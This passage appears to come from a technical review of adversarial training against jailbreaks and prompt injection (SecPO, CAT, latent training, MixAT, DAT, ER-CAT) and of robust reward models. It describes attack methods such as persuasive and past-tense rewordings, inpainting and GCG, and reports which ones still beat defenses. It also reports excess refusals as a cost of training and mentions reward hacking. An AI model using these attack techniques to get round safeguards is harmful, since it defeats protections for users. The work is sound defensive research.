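where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the original model, and $\sigma(m)=1/(1+e^{-m})$. The second fraction is there to keep the new model from drifting too far from the original. In DPO, $z$ is the injected text $x'$, so the comparison is with a model that follows the injection. SecPO (Secure Preference Optimization) changes only this, setting $z$ to the clean text.

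Suppose the original model's log-probability for the bad reply is 40 higher than for the good reply when the injection is present, and 40 lower when it is absent. Halfway through training, the new model gives both replies the same probability. With $\beta=0.1$, the value used in the experiments, DPO has $m=4$ and SecPO has $m=-4$. The size of each training update is proportional to $\sigma(-m)$, which is 0.02 for DPO and 0.98 for SecPO. DPO therefore almost stops correcting this example while the model is still as likely to give the bad reply as the good one.

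### Searching for 240 injections per example

Chen and colleagues also replaced the fixed templates with a search based on PAIR. For each of 19,157 training examples, one of Google's smaller Gemini models proposes injections, the model in training replies to them, and another Gemini model scores each reply from 1 to 10 and suggests improvements. Eight searches run in parallel for 30 rounds, producing 240 candidates. The model is then trained on the highest-scoring one, whether or not it fully succeeded.

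The model answers about 4.6 million candidates over the whole run. Training Llama 3.1 8B took 18 hours on 16 H200 GPUs, or 288 GPU-hours, not counting the computation for the Gemini models. Processing many examples at once saves the most time. Chen and colleagues estimate that even the fastest gradient-guided attacks take about a GPU-minute per example, which would total roughly 320 GPU-hours for the attacks alone.

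They then reused the finished injections to train Qwen3.6-27B, a model more than three times as large, without any new search. The training took seven hours on eight H200s, or 56 GPU-hours.

The table shows success rates for three attacks not used in training. The genetic attack and TAP, which explores a branching tree of rewrites, had up to 800 tries per example. PISmith trained a new attacker against each model and then had ten tries.

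| Model and attack | Fixed injections, DPO | Searched injections, DPO | Searched injections, SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, genetic | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TAP | 84.6% | 31.9% | 12.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PISmith | 95.1% | 23.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, genetic | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, TAP | 90.1% | 46.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PISmith | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |

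On Llama, adversarial training accounts for most of the improvement. The genetic attack's success fell by 76.8 points, with 59.9 coming from training on the searched injections and 16.9 from the new loss. On Qwen, the loss contributed more, at 47.6 points compared with 32.8 for the searched injections. The split might also change if the new loss were added first, because the two may work better together.

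The search had targeted Llama, so the injections' weaker effect on Qwen resembles the gap between offline and online training in classifiers. But Qwen differs from Llama in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the cause. With the new loss, the reused injections protected Qwen about as well as fresh ones had protected Llama.

Neither model became noticeably less useful. The average score on six tests of science, mathematics and instruction following rose from 46.9% to 47.5% for Llama and from 88.9% to 89.1% for Qwen.

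Qwen also became more robust on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which models carry out tasks with tools such as email, although its training data contained no such tasks. The genetic attack succeeded in 8.8% of cases against Qwen, 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign, and 11.3% against GPT-5.5 with its own defenses. The benchmark run had only 80 cases, so Qwen and GPT-5.5 differ by two cases.

Chen and colleagues found that many of the attacks that still worked presented an unauthorized action as a necessary step in the user's task. In 75 of 140 such cases on another benchmark, the model completed both the user's task and the attacker's. SecPO also requires the system to label untrusted text. It does not cover jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker. Chen and colleagues ran the main experiments with the models' step-by-step reasoning turned off.

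### A first comparison with perturbed embeddings

Searching for real text is slow, so Chen and colleagues also tried optimizing embeddings. They added ten embeddings to each injection and adjusted them with gradient steps to make the bad reply more likely, then trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO. They tested three positions for the embeddings, with five or ten steps each.

Attacks succeeded on 2.2% to 7.0% of examples across the six settings, all above the 1.8% for the model trained on fixed injections. Ten steps gave lower success rates than five in every position. But with the embeddings placed between sentences, ten steps also cut the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, to 25.9%, compared with 46.7% for training on fixed injections.

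This is weak evidence against embedding-space training because the test used only static attacks, which were built from templates and not adjusted to the model. The genetic attack defeated the same model that scored 1.8% here 89.1% of the time, so a low success rate for static attacks is a poor guide to how well any of the seven models would resist an attacker who adapts.

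## Does training on perturbed embeddings protect large language models from text attacks?

Training on perturbed embeddings brought no gain against prompt injections in the SecPO experiments, but it has worked better against jailbreaks. It stops most suffix attacks such as GCG and takes much less computation than R2D2, which trains on real suffixes. It gives weaker protection against harmful requests reworded in fluent language. Training on perturbed rewordings narrows that gap, but in a 2026 test one attack still succeeded on most requests.

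### Continuous adversarial training

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, introduced continuous adversarial training (CAT) for chatbots. Each training example has a harmful request $x$, the beginning of a harmful reply $t$, and a refusal $r$, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that." The program adds a separate shift $\delta_i$ to the embedding of every token in the request. It then adjusts the shifts in ten steps to make the harmful reply more likely:

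$$\delta\leftarrow\Pi_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_2\le\epsilon}\big(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_\delta\log p_\theta(t\,|\,x+\delta)\big)$$

Here $\Pi$ shortens any shift longer than $\epsilon$. For the 7-billion-parameter models, $\epsilon$ was 5% or 7.5% of the average length of the model's token embeddings. FreeLB looks for shifts that raise the loss on the correct answer, whereas CAT looks for shifts that make the model produce one particular harmful reply.

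The model then trains on the shifted request with the loss

$$L=\tfrac12\log p_\theta(t\,|\,x+\delta)-\tfrac12\log p_\theta(r\,|\,x+\delta)+L_{\text{use}}$$

As in R2D2, the three terms discourage the harmful reply, encourage the refusal and keep the model useful. Training uses seven normal conversations for every harmful request. The first term has no lower limit, so Xhonneux and colleagues make it almost flat below a cutoff (−5 for most models). They also tried R2D2's version of the first term, but found no settings that made a model both robust and somewhat useful.

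Their preference-based variant, CAPO, needs no normal conversations. It compares the model with a copy of the original, $p_0$:

$$L=\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2,\qquad h=\log\frac{p_\theta(r\,|\,x+\delta)}{p_0(r\,|\,x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(t\,|\,x+\delta)}{p_0(t\,|\,x)}$$

With $\beta=0.25$, the loss is zero when $h=2$. At that point, the odds of the refusal over the harmful reply are $e^2$ (about 7.4) times those in the original model without an attack. A larger $h$ would raise the loss again, which helps keep the model from refusing everything. The original model receives the request without any shift, a setup SecPO later used too. Shifting its input as well made training unstable.

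Finding one set of shifts takes 20 forward and backward passes, compared with 2,570 for R2D2's five steps of GCG. Over a whole training run, Xhonneux and colleagues count about 166 million passes for R2D2, 553,000 for CAPO and 234,000 for CAT. The 299-fold reduction they headline is for CAPO, and the reduction for CAT is about 700-fold. The difference in computing time is smaller, partly because GPUs can run many passes at once. In *MixAT*, Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) needed about 13 GPU-hours to train the chatbot Zephyr-7B with CAT, roughly a tenth of the 128 that R2D2 took.

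### The original results

Xhonneux and colleagues tested each model on 40 harmful requests from HarmBench. They used the attacks GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, which uses a genetic search to write jailbreaks. The table shows attack success rates before and after training.

| Model and training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, CAT | 75% → 5% | 60% → 0% | 87.5% → 10% |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 87.5% → 17.5% | 65% → 0% | 90% → 77.5% |
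| Phi-3 Mini, CAT | 25% → 5% | 12.5% → 2.5% | 40% → 40% |
| Phi-3 Mini, CAPO | 25% → 0% | 12.5% → 0% | 40% → 0% |

(The paper's results table labels the Zephyr model CAPO, but the text and the training settings point to CAT.)

Robustness to small shifts in embeddings therefore carried over to real text, and did so reliably for GCG and AutoDAN. Against PAIR, however, CAT barely helped Mistral and did not help Phi-3 at all. R2D2 stopped GCG and AutoDAN completely, but PAIR still succeeded against it on a large share of requests, which the paper reports as 40% in one place and 60% in another.

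The shifts account for nearly all of the gain. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma, a small Google model, with the CAPO loss but no shifts, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 percentage points. With shifts found in a single step, the rate fell by 62.5 points, slightly more than with ten steps. They didn't test random shifts, which worked about as well as adversarial ones when Aghajanyan and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa.

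The protection also has a limit. An embedding attack with no restriction on size broke every model they tested it on.

Zephyr became somewhat less useful. Its score on MT-Bench, a conversation test, fell from 7.28 to 5.51 out of 10. The R2D2 model scored 5.74.

### Perturbing internal activations

Latent adversarial training shifts a model's internal activations instead of its input embeddings. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) hoped that this would protect against failures developers had not anticipated. As text passes through a model's layers, the activations represent it in more compressed and abstract ways. Many different inputs may lead to similar harmful behavior inside the model, so a developer may be able to trigger that behavior by shifting activations, without finding any of the inputs. Some shifted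 activations correspond to no possible text, but Casper and colleagues see this as an advantage because the search can reach states that the developer's test inputs miss.

Casper and colleagues trained models while shifting the activations of one fairly early layer to raise the loss on the correct output. For a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, they chose layer 3 of 24 and tested the result on misleading examples written by people. On their combined measure of clean and adversarial performance, this latent training improved the classifier by only about 1% more than training on shifted embeddings did. Both kinds of training sometimes made a language model more likely to respond to a hidden trigger that the researchers had planted in it.

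Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, choose perturbations that make a particular harmful reply more likely, as CAT does. For Llama 2 7B, they perturb the input embeddings and layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together, with a separate size limit for each layer. Within those layers, they perturb only the activations at the prompt's tokens.

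On Llama 3 8B, the combined method lowered PAIR's success rate from 8.9% to 3.3% and GCG's from 19.7% to 0.9%. Training on refusals without perturbation lowered GCG's to 3.9% but left PAIR's at 14.3%. The Llama 3 experiment had no model trained with embedding shifts alone, so it doesn't show how much the deeper shifts added. Sheshadri and colleagues did make that comparison on Llama 2, where the combined method was the most robust on average. It used over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours.

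The method seems hard to tune. Dékány and colleagues used the official code to train two versions of Zephyr. For 97.5% of prompts, at least one of their attacks succeeded against one version. The rate was 52.5% for the other version, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 56.2% to 22.9%, about what guessing would give.

### MixAT: perturbing reworded requests

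CAT's perturbations stay close to the original request. But many jailbreaks turn a blunt request into a long, friendly one. In one example, a demand for propaganda about the Khmer Rouge becomes a personal story about elderly neighbors in Cambodia, followed by a polite request for a "thoughtful article". The embeddings of such a text are far from those of the original.

MixAT therefore rewords the request first and perturbs the embeddings of the new version. Its perturbation set is

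$$\mathcal{S}(x)=\big\{\,e(x')+\delta\;:\;x'\in\mathcal{R}(x),\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\epsilon\,\big\}$$

where $\mathcal{R}(x)$ contains persuasive rewordings of $x$ and $e(x')$ is the embeddings of one of them. A language model writes the rewordings using 40 persuasion strategies. By default, each batch has a 50% chance of using reworded requests and otherwise uses the originals. The program then adds embedding shifts in either case, with the same ten steps and three-part loss as CAT.

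The table shows attack success rates for Zephyr-7B. The "any attack" column gives the share of prompts on which at least one attack succeeded, counting plain harmful requests and six kinds of jailbreak. The last column shows how many harmless requests the model answered.

| Training | Persuasive rewording | PAIR | GCG | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100% | 98.8% |
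| R2D2 | 65.0% | 7.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT | 40.0% | 42.5% | 5.0% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| Rewordings alone | 2.5% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Rewordings and CAT, separately | 2.5% | 15.0% | 10.0% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| MixAT | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with GCG suffixes | 0% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

R2D2 and training on rewordings alone have the same total because each defends well against only one type of attack. R2D2 stopped every GCG suffix but only about a third of the persuasive rewordings. Training on rewordings stopped nearly all of the rewordings, but GCG still succeeded on more than half of the prompts. An attacker with both methods needs only one to work, so the total stays high unless training covers both.

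Perturbing the rewordings, as MixAT does, worked better than alternating between plain rewordings and perturbed originals. Dékány and colleagues compared the two methods at nine proportions of rewordings, and MixAT had the lower total at eight. Generating the attacks against the model as it trained also helped. When they made all the training attacks in advance, the total rose from 15% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 55% on Llama 3 8B. Classifiers showed a similar gap between offline and online training.

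Training with MixAT took four hours on two A100 GPUs, less than CAT's six hours and 40 minutes, mainly because it ran for fewer steps. Adding GCG suffixes made training almost eight times as long, though they were only 10% of the mix.

When Qwen2.5 models were trained with MixAT, at least one attack succeeded on 15% of prompts for the 14-billion-parameter model and 7.5% for the 32-billion-parameter model. With CAT, the rates were 92.5% and 82.5%. MixAT did much worse on Mistral 7B, where the rate was 52.5%.

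### How firm these numbers are

Each attack success rate comes from 40 prompts, so one prompt changes it by 2.5 percentage points. MixAT's 15% means that attacks succeeded on six prompts, which gives a 95% confidence range of roughly 6% to 30%. Adding GCG suffixes lowered the count to three, a difference that could easily be due to chance, whereas the gap between MixAT and CAT is too large to be easily explained that way.

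The attacks are partly random. When Dékány and colleagues attacked the same CAT model three times, at least one attack succeeded on 70%, 40% and 55% of prompts, so 70% probably overstates the model's weakness. For MixAT, the rates were 12.5%, 17.5% and 15%. The researchers also tested 240 prompts using only the attacks that take less computation, leaving out GCG and human-written jailbreaks. At least one of these attacks succeeded on 56.2% of prompts against CAT and 6.7% against MixAT.

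The main experiments trained and tested the models with weights compressed to 4 bits. Without this compression, the total rose to 22.5% for MixAT and 90% for CAT, so a developer who uses uncompressed weights should expect less protection than the table suggests.

### The price in refusals

A model that refuses everything resists every jailbreak, so a low attack success rate means little without a test on harmless requests. The last column of the table uses XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests designed to detect excess refusal. Zephyr refused about two thirds of them after training with R2D2 and about half after training with CAT.

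Common benchmarks can miss this problem. Researchers usually run MMLU without the formatting that marks a user's message in a chat, so a model may answer normally on the benchmark and still refuse real users. When Xhonneux and colleagues added the formatting, ordinary Zephyr refused none of 5,700 MMLU questions, while the CAT version refused 217 and R2D2 refused 308.

R2D2 also seems to have learned the style of harmful training requests, which are mostly short commands. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", and it explained how to build a bomb when asked with the same polite wording. It answered 42.5% of 40 harmless requests written as commands, while the CAT version of Zephyr answered nearly all of them. The CAT model's high score on these simple requests did not carry over to XSTest, where it answered only 50.8%.

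The same dependence on style may make R2D2 look more robust than it is. In Dékány and colleagues' tests, PAIR succeeded against it on 7.5% of HarmBench prompts but on 87.5% of 40 harmful requests from XSTest.

MixAT's apparent improvement over CAT, at 74.0%, depends heavily on the training run. Three runs with identical settings answered 88.4%, 74.0% and 62.8% of the XSTest requests, although their attack totals were all 12.5%. The advantage also disappeared on other models, with MixAT answering 40.0% on Llama 3 8B and 40.4% on Qwen2.5 14B, compared with 48.4% and 52.4% for CAT.

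Most of the excess refusals may come from perturbing the short original requests. When Dékány and colleagues perturbed only rewordings, Zephyr answered 93.6% of XSTest prompts, and at least one attack succeeded on 12.5% of prompts. Plain harmful requests worked 7.5% of the time, up from zero. This was a single run, so variation between runs could explain part of the improvement.

### Tests of these defenses in 2026

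Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, attacked the released CAT version of Zephyr again. GCG succeeded on 15% of 40 prompts, while AutoDAN, plain requests and human-written jailbreaks each succeeded on at most 2.5%. They did not use PAIR or persuasive rewordings, the attacks that had worked best against this model, so the low rates provide little information about its main weakness.

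WARDEN changes how training combines the losses from different examples. CAT averages them, whereas WARDEN gives more weight to the examples on which the attack does best. If two examples have losses of 1 and 3, averaging weights them equally, while one setting of WARDEN gives them weights of 12% and 88%. On Mistral 7B, using this weighting with CAPO lowered the average attack success rate from 44.1% to 20.6%. On Llama 3 8B, the model trained with CAT and one version of WARDEN resisted every attack but answered only 65% of simple harmless requests.

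Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, ran a much harder test. They used 100 harmful requests and five attacks on versions of Llama 3 8B, including the released ones trained with latent perturbations and with MixAT plus GCG suffixes, and a CAT version they trained themselves. The strongest attack, a 2025 method called inpainting, uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text instead of only continuing it. The attack gives this model the beginning of a harmful reply, and the model fills in a request that could have come before it.

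| Llama 3 8B | GCG | PAIR | Inpainting | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defense | 39% | 30% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 88% | 88% |
| Latent adversarial training | 9% | 15% | 94% | 94% |
| MixAT with GCG suffixes | 4% | 3% | 77% | 77% |

In Dékány and colleagues' own tests of the same MixAT model, at least one attack had succeeded on only 15% of prompts. The new total of 77% comes entirely from inpainting. Inpainting draws on a prepared set of 1,024 prompts and doesn't adjust them to the defended model, so it is not even an adaptive attack. It does get many tries, though, and only one has to succeed. Hu and colleagues did not test the Zephyr models, so this experiment doesn't show how far MixAT's 15% on Zephyr would rise.

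Hu and colleagues then trained on prompts from the diffusion model. Their method, DAT, generates 1,000 prompts for each harmful reply, keeps the 16 that work best, and applies CAT's embedding shifts to them. At least one attack still succeeded on 36% of requests against Llama 3 8B and 18% against Qwen2.5 14B. The comparison favors DAT, because it trained on the kind of prompt that was most effective in the test. The embedding shifts were still necessary to stop an attack that randomly scrambles words and changes characters, which succeeded on 88% of requests without them and 0% with them. Inpainting succeeded on 23% without the shifts and 32% with them.

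DAT did not reduce excess refusals. It answered 46.4% of XSTest requests, the same as CAT, while the undefended model answered 66.0%. (Dékány and colleagues had measured 98.0% for the undefended model, so the two papers' scores aren't comparable.)

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* that most latent training is narrow in a different way. It aims every shift at a fixed harmful reply, so the model practices refusing only a few kinds of bad behavior. They search for several shifts at once, with no target reply. The search scores shifts to an early layer by the changes they cause in a deeper layer, and the score is higher when those changes are larger or point in different directions. For example, two changes of length 1 score 1.41 if they are identical and 2 if they are perpendicular. The model then learns to refuse harmful requests under all of the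 shifts. Chen and colleagues report better robustness without excessive refusals in tests that included requests written as code and in other languages.

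## Why does robustness carry over from one kind of attack to another only in part?

Continuous adversarial training (CAT) trains a chatbot on harmful requests with shifted embeddings, never on GCG suffixes. In tests by Hu and colleagues, it still stopped most GCG attacks on Llama 3 8B, but it stopped few inpainting attacks. Researchers have proposed three explanations for such uneven protection, more than one of which could be true: shifted embeddings stand in for nearby text but not for distant text, the training prompts are too similar, or different kinds of attack exploit different weaknesses.

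### Shifted embeddings as a stand-in for nearby text

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, study the same kind of linear transformer as the earlier proof about suffix length, again with $N$ solved regression examples, but add an embedding matrix $W$ that multiplies each input first. During training, an attacker shifts the embedding of every solved example by up to $\epsilon$. Afterwards, a different attacker shifts the inputs themselves, by up to $\rho$ each, for the last $M$ examples. The expected squared error under that later attack is at most on the order of

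$$\Big(1+\frac{M\rho^2}{N^2}\Big)\,\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}+\text{constant}$$

where the singular values $\sigma_i$ measure how much $W$ stretches inputs in different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest of them. For a given $W$, the fraction shrinks as $\epsilon$ grows, so training against larger embedding shifts tightens the limit on what an input attack can do.

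In this system, embedding shifts cover nearby inputs. Moving an input by $\delta$ moves its embedding by $W\delta$, which is at most $\sigma_{\max}\rho$ long, so a ball of that radius around the original embedding contains every embedding the later attacker can produce.

The proof assumes normally distributed inputs, answers that are exactly linear in them, particular starting weights, and embeddings with no more dimensions than the inputs. It also replaces the training loss with a simpler upper bound. $W$ in the formula is the matrix after training, which may depend on $\epsilon$, so a larger radius doesn't guarantee a smaller bound.

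A bigger problem is the constant, which comes from the average squared size of the correct answers. Because of it, the bound never falls below the error of a model that always answers zero. For a fixed $W$, the trained model's predictions also shrink toward zero as $\epsilon$ grows. A model that ignores its input is hard to attack but not useful, like a chatbot that refuses every request.

The formula does suggest a change to CAT. The bound is smaller when no singular value is very large or very small. With $\epsilon=1$ and singular values of 2 and 1, the fraction is 17/2, or 8.5. If both are 1.5, it is about 1.7. Fu and Wang therefore add a penalty on the spread of the singular values, and call the result ER-CAT:

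$$L_{\text{CAT}}+\beta\sum_i(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma)^2$$

They tested it on six chat models with 100 harmful requests, using four suffix attacks, PAIR, and DeepInception, which wraps a request in a role-play story. The table shows results for two of the attacks. Each cell gives the result before adversarial training, after CAT, and after ER-CAT. The win rate is the share of answers that a judge model preferred to those of an older OpenAI model, adjusted for answer length.

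| Model | GCG success (%) | PAIR success (%) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6 / 12.6 / 16.4 | 64.4 / 7.8 / 16.0 | 76.9 / 36.7 / 65.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6 / 7.4 / 7.6 | 56.0 / 12.2 / 16.2 | 91.0 / 15.8 / 29.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0 / 23.6 / 15.6 | 24.2 / 13.4 / 4.6 | 86.7 / 67.5 / 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2 / 3.4 / 2.4 | 41.8 / 5.0 / 3.8 | 86.0 / 45.7 / 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2 / 20.6 / 16.8 | 46.2 / 15.2 / 13.6 | 91.1 / 77.1 / 74.1 |
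| Gemma 2B | 41.8 / 18.0 / 16.0 | 21.0 / 4.4 / 3.6 | 64.0 / 41.8 / 40.4 |

ER-CAT was clearly better than CAT on Llama 2, where it was more robust to all six attacks and almost as useful. On Vicuna it was less robust but much more useful, and on Llama 3.1 its win rate was 16 points lower, with little gain in robustness.

These results are a weak test of the theory, because ER-CAT also gives the safety terms in CAT's loss a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.5. That alone could make a model more useful and less robust, as happened with Vicuna and Mistral. Raising $\beta$ from 0.2 to 1 on two models had no consistent effect on either robustness or usefulness. Fu and Wang suspect that their optimizer, which rescales gradients, cancels much of the change.

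The main tests also keep the radius at 0.05, so they don't check the prediction that a larger one helps. Fu and Wang varied the radius only on Vicuna and Qwen. With CAT, Vicuna's usefulness fell quickly as the radius grew, and Qwen's results were very sensitive to the radius.

Shifted embeddings probably don't stand in for nearby text in a real chatbot. When Liu and colleagues rounded slightly shifted embeddings back to tokens, they always got the original text. CAT also protects against text that is much further from the original. It lowered the success rate in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and attack that Fu and Wang tested, including every test with PAIR and DeepInception, whose prompts look nothing like the original request.

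A small radius doesn't explain the failures either. Hu and colleagues trained their CAT models with a limit on the number of steps but effectively none on the radius, and inpainting still succeeded on 88% of requests against Llama and 92% against Qwen. In the SecPO experiments on prompt injection by Chen and colleagues, embedding shifts didn't help even against fixed attacks.

### Training prompts that are too much alike

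A chatbot can comply with a harmful request because its training data never included that way of asking. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2025) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword requests for instructions as questions about how people did the same thing in the past. With 20 rewordings per request, the attack success rate against R2D2, the model trained on GCG suffixes, rose from 23% to 98%. The rate after rewording was 56% and 79% under stricter judges, but the increase was large under every judge. Future-tense questions worked almost as well against R2D2, at 94%.

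Andriushchenko and Flammarion then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense versions of 50 requests and tested it on 50 others. When these refusals made up 5% of the training mix, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 0%, so the model had learned to handle past-tense requests beyond those it trained on. However, wrong refusals of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests rose from 3% to 22%. When the refusals made up only 2% of the mix, wrong refusals rose to just 6%, but the attack still succeeded on 24% of requests.

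Adding examples for each new wording requires knowing the wording in advance. Distributional adversarial training (DAT) is meant to avoid this by generating varied prompts automatically. Hu and colleagues, who proposed it, divide the error of adversarial training into two parts. One arises because a small set of training prompts covers few of the ways people write harmful requests, and the other because the search around each prompt may miss the worst perturbation. CAT addresses the search but does not change the set of prompts.

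DAT replaces CAT's fixed prompts with prompts $x$ that a diffusion language model writes to fit a harmful reply $t$, as in the inpainting attack:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{t}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{diff}}(x|t)}\Big[\max_\delta L_{\text{adv}}(x+\delta,t,r)\Big]+\lambda L_{\text{KL}}$$

The embedding shift $\delta$ and the refusal $r$ work as in CAT. The last term keeps the chatbot's answers to ordinary requests close to the original model's.

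Let $R$ be the average worst-case loss over the prompts that would naturally lead to harmful replies, and $R_{\text{diff}}$ the same average over the diffusion model's prompts. Hu and colleagues prove that

$$|R-R_{\text{diff}}|\le 2M\eta$$

if the loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$, and the two distributions of prompts differ by at most $\eta$ on average. This difference, the total variation distance, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no prompt in common. The proof works because at most a share $\eta$ of the probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, and moving a prompt changes its loss by at most $2M$. With $M=5$ and $\eta=0.1$, the two averages differ by at most 1. With $\eta=1$ the limit is 10, which is no information, since any two numbers between −5 and 5 are at least that close.

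The fidelity assumption is that $\eta$ is small, but Hu and colleagues don't measure $\eta$. Their training also departs from the theorem in two ways. It keeps only the most effective generated prompts, which changes their distribution, and it drops the loss cutoffs that CAT uses, so nothing enforces $M$. Even a small $\eta$ would bound only an average, and an attacker can search for rare prompts.

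The experiments are better evidence than the bound. Training Llama 3 8B on 16 generated prompts per harmful behavior instead of 1 lowered inpainting's success rate from 54% to 22%, while the share of harmless XSTest requests the model answered stayed at about 40%. The kind of prompt mattered even more than the number. When Hu and colleagues trained on the 16 least effective prompts instead of the 16 most effective, inpainting succeeded on 61% of requests, compared with 54% after training on a single effective prompt.

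DAT trains on the kind of prompt that inpainting produces, so PAIR is a fairer test of how well it resists simple rewording. On Llama, PAIR succeeded on 8% of requests against DAT and 13% against CAT. On Qwen, it succeeded on none against DAT and 14% against CAT. *MixAT*, which trains on persuasive rewordings, did about as well as DAT, with PAIR succeeding on 3% of requests on Llama and 2% on Qwen. Hu and colleagues give past-tense questions and translation as reasons for developing DAT, but they tested neither.

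The narrow range of training prompts doesn't fully explain why robustness carries over only in part. CAT stops most GCG attacks without training on anything like them, and DAT's wider coverage of prompts doesn't improve on that. On Llama, GCG succeeded on 4% of requests against CAT and 8% against DAT. Training on varied prompts also left the model vulnerable to scrambled text until Hu and colleagues added the embedding shifts.

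### Attacks that exploit different weaknesses

If two attacks exploit different weaknesses, fixing one weakness may not protect against the other attack. Results on classifiers already suggested this, since training BERT on character edits left TextFooler's success rate at about 95%. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* tests the idea more systematically on three kinds of model that score text: retrievers, which find passages relevant to a search query; rerankers, which reorder the best of those passages by reading each one together with the query; and reward models, which score a chatbot's answers.

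Failures are easy to define for these models, since a worse text should not outscore a better one. The researchers took irrelevant passages, or answers that people had rejected, and edited them to raise their scores. They used simple edits (such as swapping letters or deleting words), HotFlip's gradient-guided token swaps, and swaps proposed by a masked language model. An attack succeeded if the irrelevant passage ranked first or the rejected answer outscored the preferred one. Each search kept 16 versions of a text and tried 256 new ones per step, for up to 512 steps.

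Two other attacks insert text. One adds an unrelated sentence to a good text and succeeds if the score rises at all. The other adds the search query to an irrelevant passage.

Most of the training methods make a single change to each text and penalize the model if the altered text $x'$ scores higher than the original $x$:

$$L+w\,\max\big(0,\,s(x')-s(x)\big)^2$$

If an unrelated sentence raises an answer's score from 2.0 to 2.5, the penalty is $0.25w$; if it lowers the score, there is no penalty. Embedding perturbation takes one PGD step and adds the loss at the shifted point. Paraphrase training trains the model to give a text and its paraphrase similar scores. The combined method uses all of these except paraphrase training, which had helped little.

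The table shows attack success rates for a reward model built on Llama 3.2 3B. The numbers in parentheses are the average number of edits, with each failed attack counted as 512.

| Training | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Masked-model swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
| Simple edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% |
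| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% |
| Embedding perturbation | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) | 1.99% |
| Inserted text | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% (128) | 94.0% (118) | 98.7% (61) | 2.23% |
| Combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

Training on gradient-guided swaps lowered their success rate by 27 points, while training on embedding perturbations lowered it by less than 3. Swaps from the masked language model, which none of the training methods used, still succeeded at least 96% of the time. The attacks did become harder, though. A successful gradient-guided attack took about 73 edits against the ordinary model and about 140 against the combined one. The researchers also warn that a smaller search budget would have made the defenses look much better than they are.

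Inserted sentences rarely fooled the reward model to begin with, so the effect of training is easier to see in the retriever and reranker. They fooled the ordinary retriever 31.2% of the time and the ordinary reranker 21.1% of the time. Training on inserted text reduced these rates to 10.2% for the retriever and 0.2% for the reranker. Every other single method left the rate at 28% or higher for the retriever and 20% or higher for the reranker, and training the reranker on simple edits raised its rate slightly, to 23.0%.

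The combined method was usually the most robust, with little or no loss of ordinary performance. The average benchmark score rose from 57.0 to 57.7 for the retriever and from 61.5 to 62.4 for the reranker, and fell from 63.3 to 62.9 for the reward model. But the combined method did not always beat a specialized one. Gradient-guided swaps succeeded 94.5% of the time against the reranker trained with the combined method, compared with 88.3% against the one trained only on those swaps.

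A more robust reward model also helped train better chatbots. During reinforcement learning, a chatbot may produce answers that score highly without being good, which is called reward hacking. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with an ordinary reward model and with combined ones, then had a Gemini model compare the resulting chatbots on 1,774 prompts. Gemini picked the chatbot trained with the medium-strength combined reward model 46.3% of the time and the one trained with the ordinary reward model 42.6% of the time. The rest were ties. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model, the shares were 46.1% and 39.9%. Chatbots trained with the combined reward models also drifted less.

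The gain is small but probably comes from robustness. At high training strength, the combined reward model predicted preferences in held-out data less well than the ordinary one, but the chatbots it trained still won by about the same margin.

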